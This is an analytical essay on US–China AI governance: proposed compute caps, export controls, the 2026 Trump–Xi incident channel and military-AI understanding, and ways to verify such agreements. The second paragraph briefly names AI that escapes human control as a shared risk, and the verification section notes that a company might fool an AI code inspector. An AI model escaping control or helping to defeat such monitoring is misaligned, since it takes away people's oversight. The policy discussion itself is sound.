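The NPT's five nuclear powers promised to disarm and did not, so a limit that applied to the leader from the first day would reassure excluded states more than another promise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. It mentions 10²⁵ calculations as one threshold in existing proposals, which is about 3,900 H100 chips running for 100 days on the assumptions used earlier. American companies have already trained models well beyond this level, so a ceiling there would restrict them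 at least as much as their Chinese rivals. The ceiling would also have to come down as algorithms improved, and the paper suggests that an expert panel revise it regularly.

There is little precedent for such restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar result with game theory. In his basic model, the United States and China both grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding decisive weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first made matters worse. Cooperation against the spread of AI became possible when he added dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.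 A shared belief in those dangers is therefore very important, but governments cannot create it through negotiation.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would slow China first. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that stopping AI altogether is unworkable because someone else would carry on. Democracies could instead gain time to build powerful AI more carefully by withholding chips and chipmaking machines from autocracies for a few years. Within democracies, laws that apply to every AI company could restrain them all, so that none loses out by being careful.

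The argument that controls give the United States more time for safety answers Americans who fear that caution means losing to China. It offers China very little, apart from a lower risk of an American accident. China would be forced to slow down, and would then have to trust the United States to use its longer lead for safety and not for dominance. Moscow objected to a similar sequence in the Baruch Plan. Anthropic also has an interest in weaker Chinese competitors, which will not help to persuade Beijing.

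The two governments could instead take their steps together. The United States might cap its largest training runs and ease some chip controls while China accepted the same cap and let inspectors check it. Each step would have to be small enough that either country could survive the other's cheating. Because the leading models are only about four months apart, neither side has much room for error.

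### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and President Trump met him again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their governments describe the results differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November; a channel for incidents; agreement to call AI "super intelligence" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November; a channel for incidents |
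| November | Humans must be involved in military decisions that AI makes | Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control |

The September accounts agree on substance, though Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) omits Trump's preferred name for the technology. It adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts who spoke to the press still thought the new working groups could keep disputes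 from escalating.

The November accounts differ more. Bessent announced the military understanding on television the day after the meeting and called it one of the trip's main achievements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's general appeal for human control but mentions no agreement on military AI. Bessent's own wording also changed, from "any military decisions" to launching a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target could break the first rule without breaking the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

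China may well agree with Bessent's version, since it fits what Xi said. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement. The new understanding would cover far more weapons, so written confirmation from China would be useful.

None of this limits how powerful either country's AI can become, and the chip controls stayed in place. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The incident channel may still matter. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963,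 five years before the NPT opened for signature, and trusted each other no more then than Washington and Beijing do now.

### How anyone could check

A rule about chips is the easiest to check. Governments could register each advanced chip when it leaves the factory, record every sale and make data centres identify their customers. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add controls inside the hardware. A chip might stop working without a fresh licence, or be unable to connect to more than a fixed number of others. They concede that some of these controls, particularly those that require changes to the chip, are not ready for use. If Washington issued the licences, it could also switch off chips in Chinese data centres. China was already suspicious of possible security risks in Nvidia's H20 and would be unlikely to accept this, so the two countries would need a licensing system that neither could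 operate alone.

A ban on certain research would be harder to enforce. Scher lists 28 possible methods of doing so, many of them borrowed from other fields. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could work full time inside AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power stations since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only violations, so foreign inspectors would never see the trade secrets. But nobody has shown how to ensure that such a system receives all the code, or that the company cannot fool it.

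Scher guesses that a credible ban alone would cut effort on forbidden research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most companies and researchers obey the law. But a ban would not help against a secret government project, which is what Washington and Beijing would fear most from each other. Such a project could do much of its research on groups of chips too small to find.

The promise to keep humans in charge of military AI may be the hardest to verify. An inspector could watch an officer approve a strike during a demonstration, but a software update could remove that step the next day. Inspection can also ruin a weapon. A missile is just as useful after someone has counted it, but Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that a cyber weapon gets almost all its value from secrecy.

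Great powers have seldom accepted inspections as intrusive as those the IAEA conducts in smaller countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds both the United States and China, is stricter on paper. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power.
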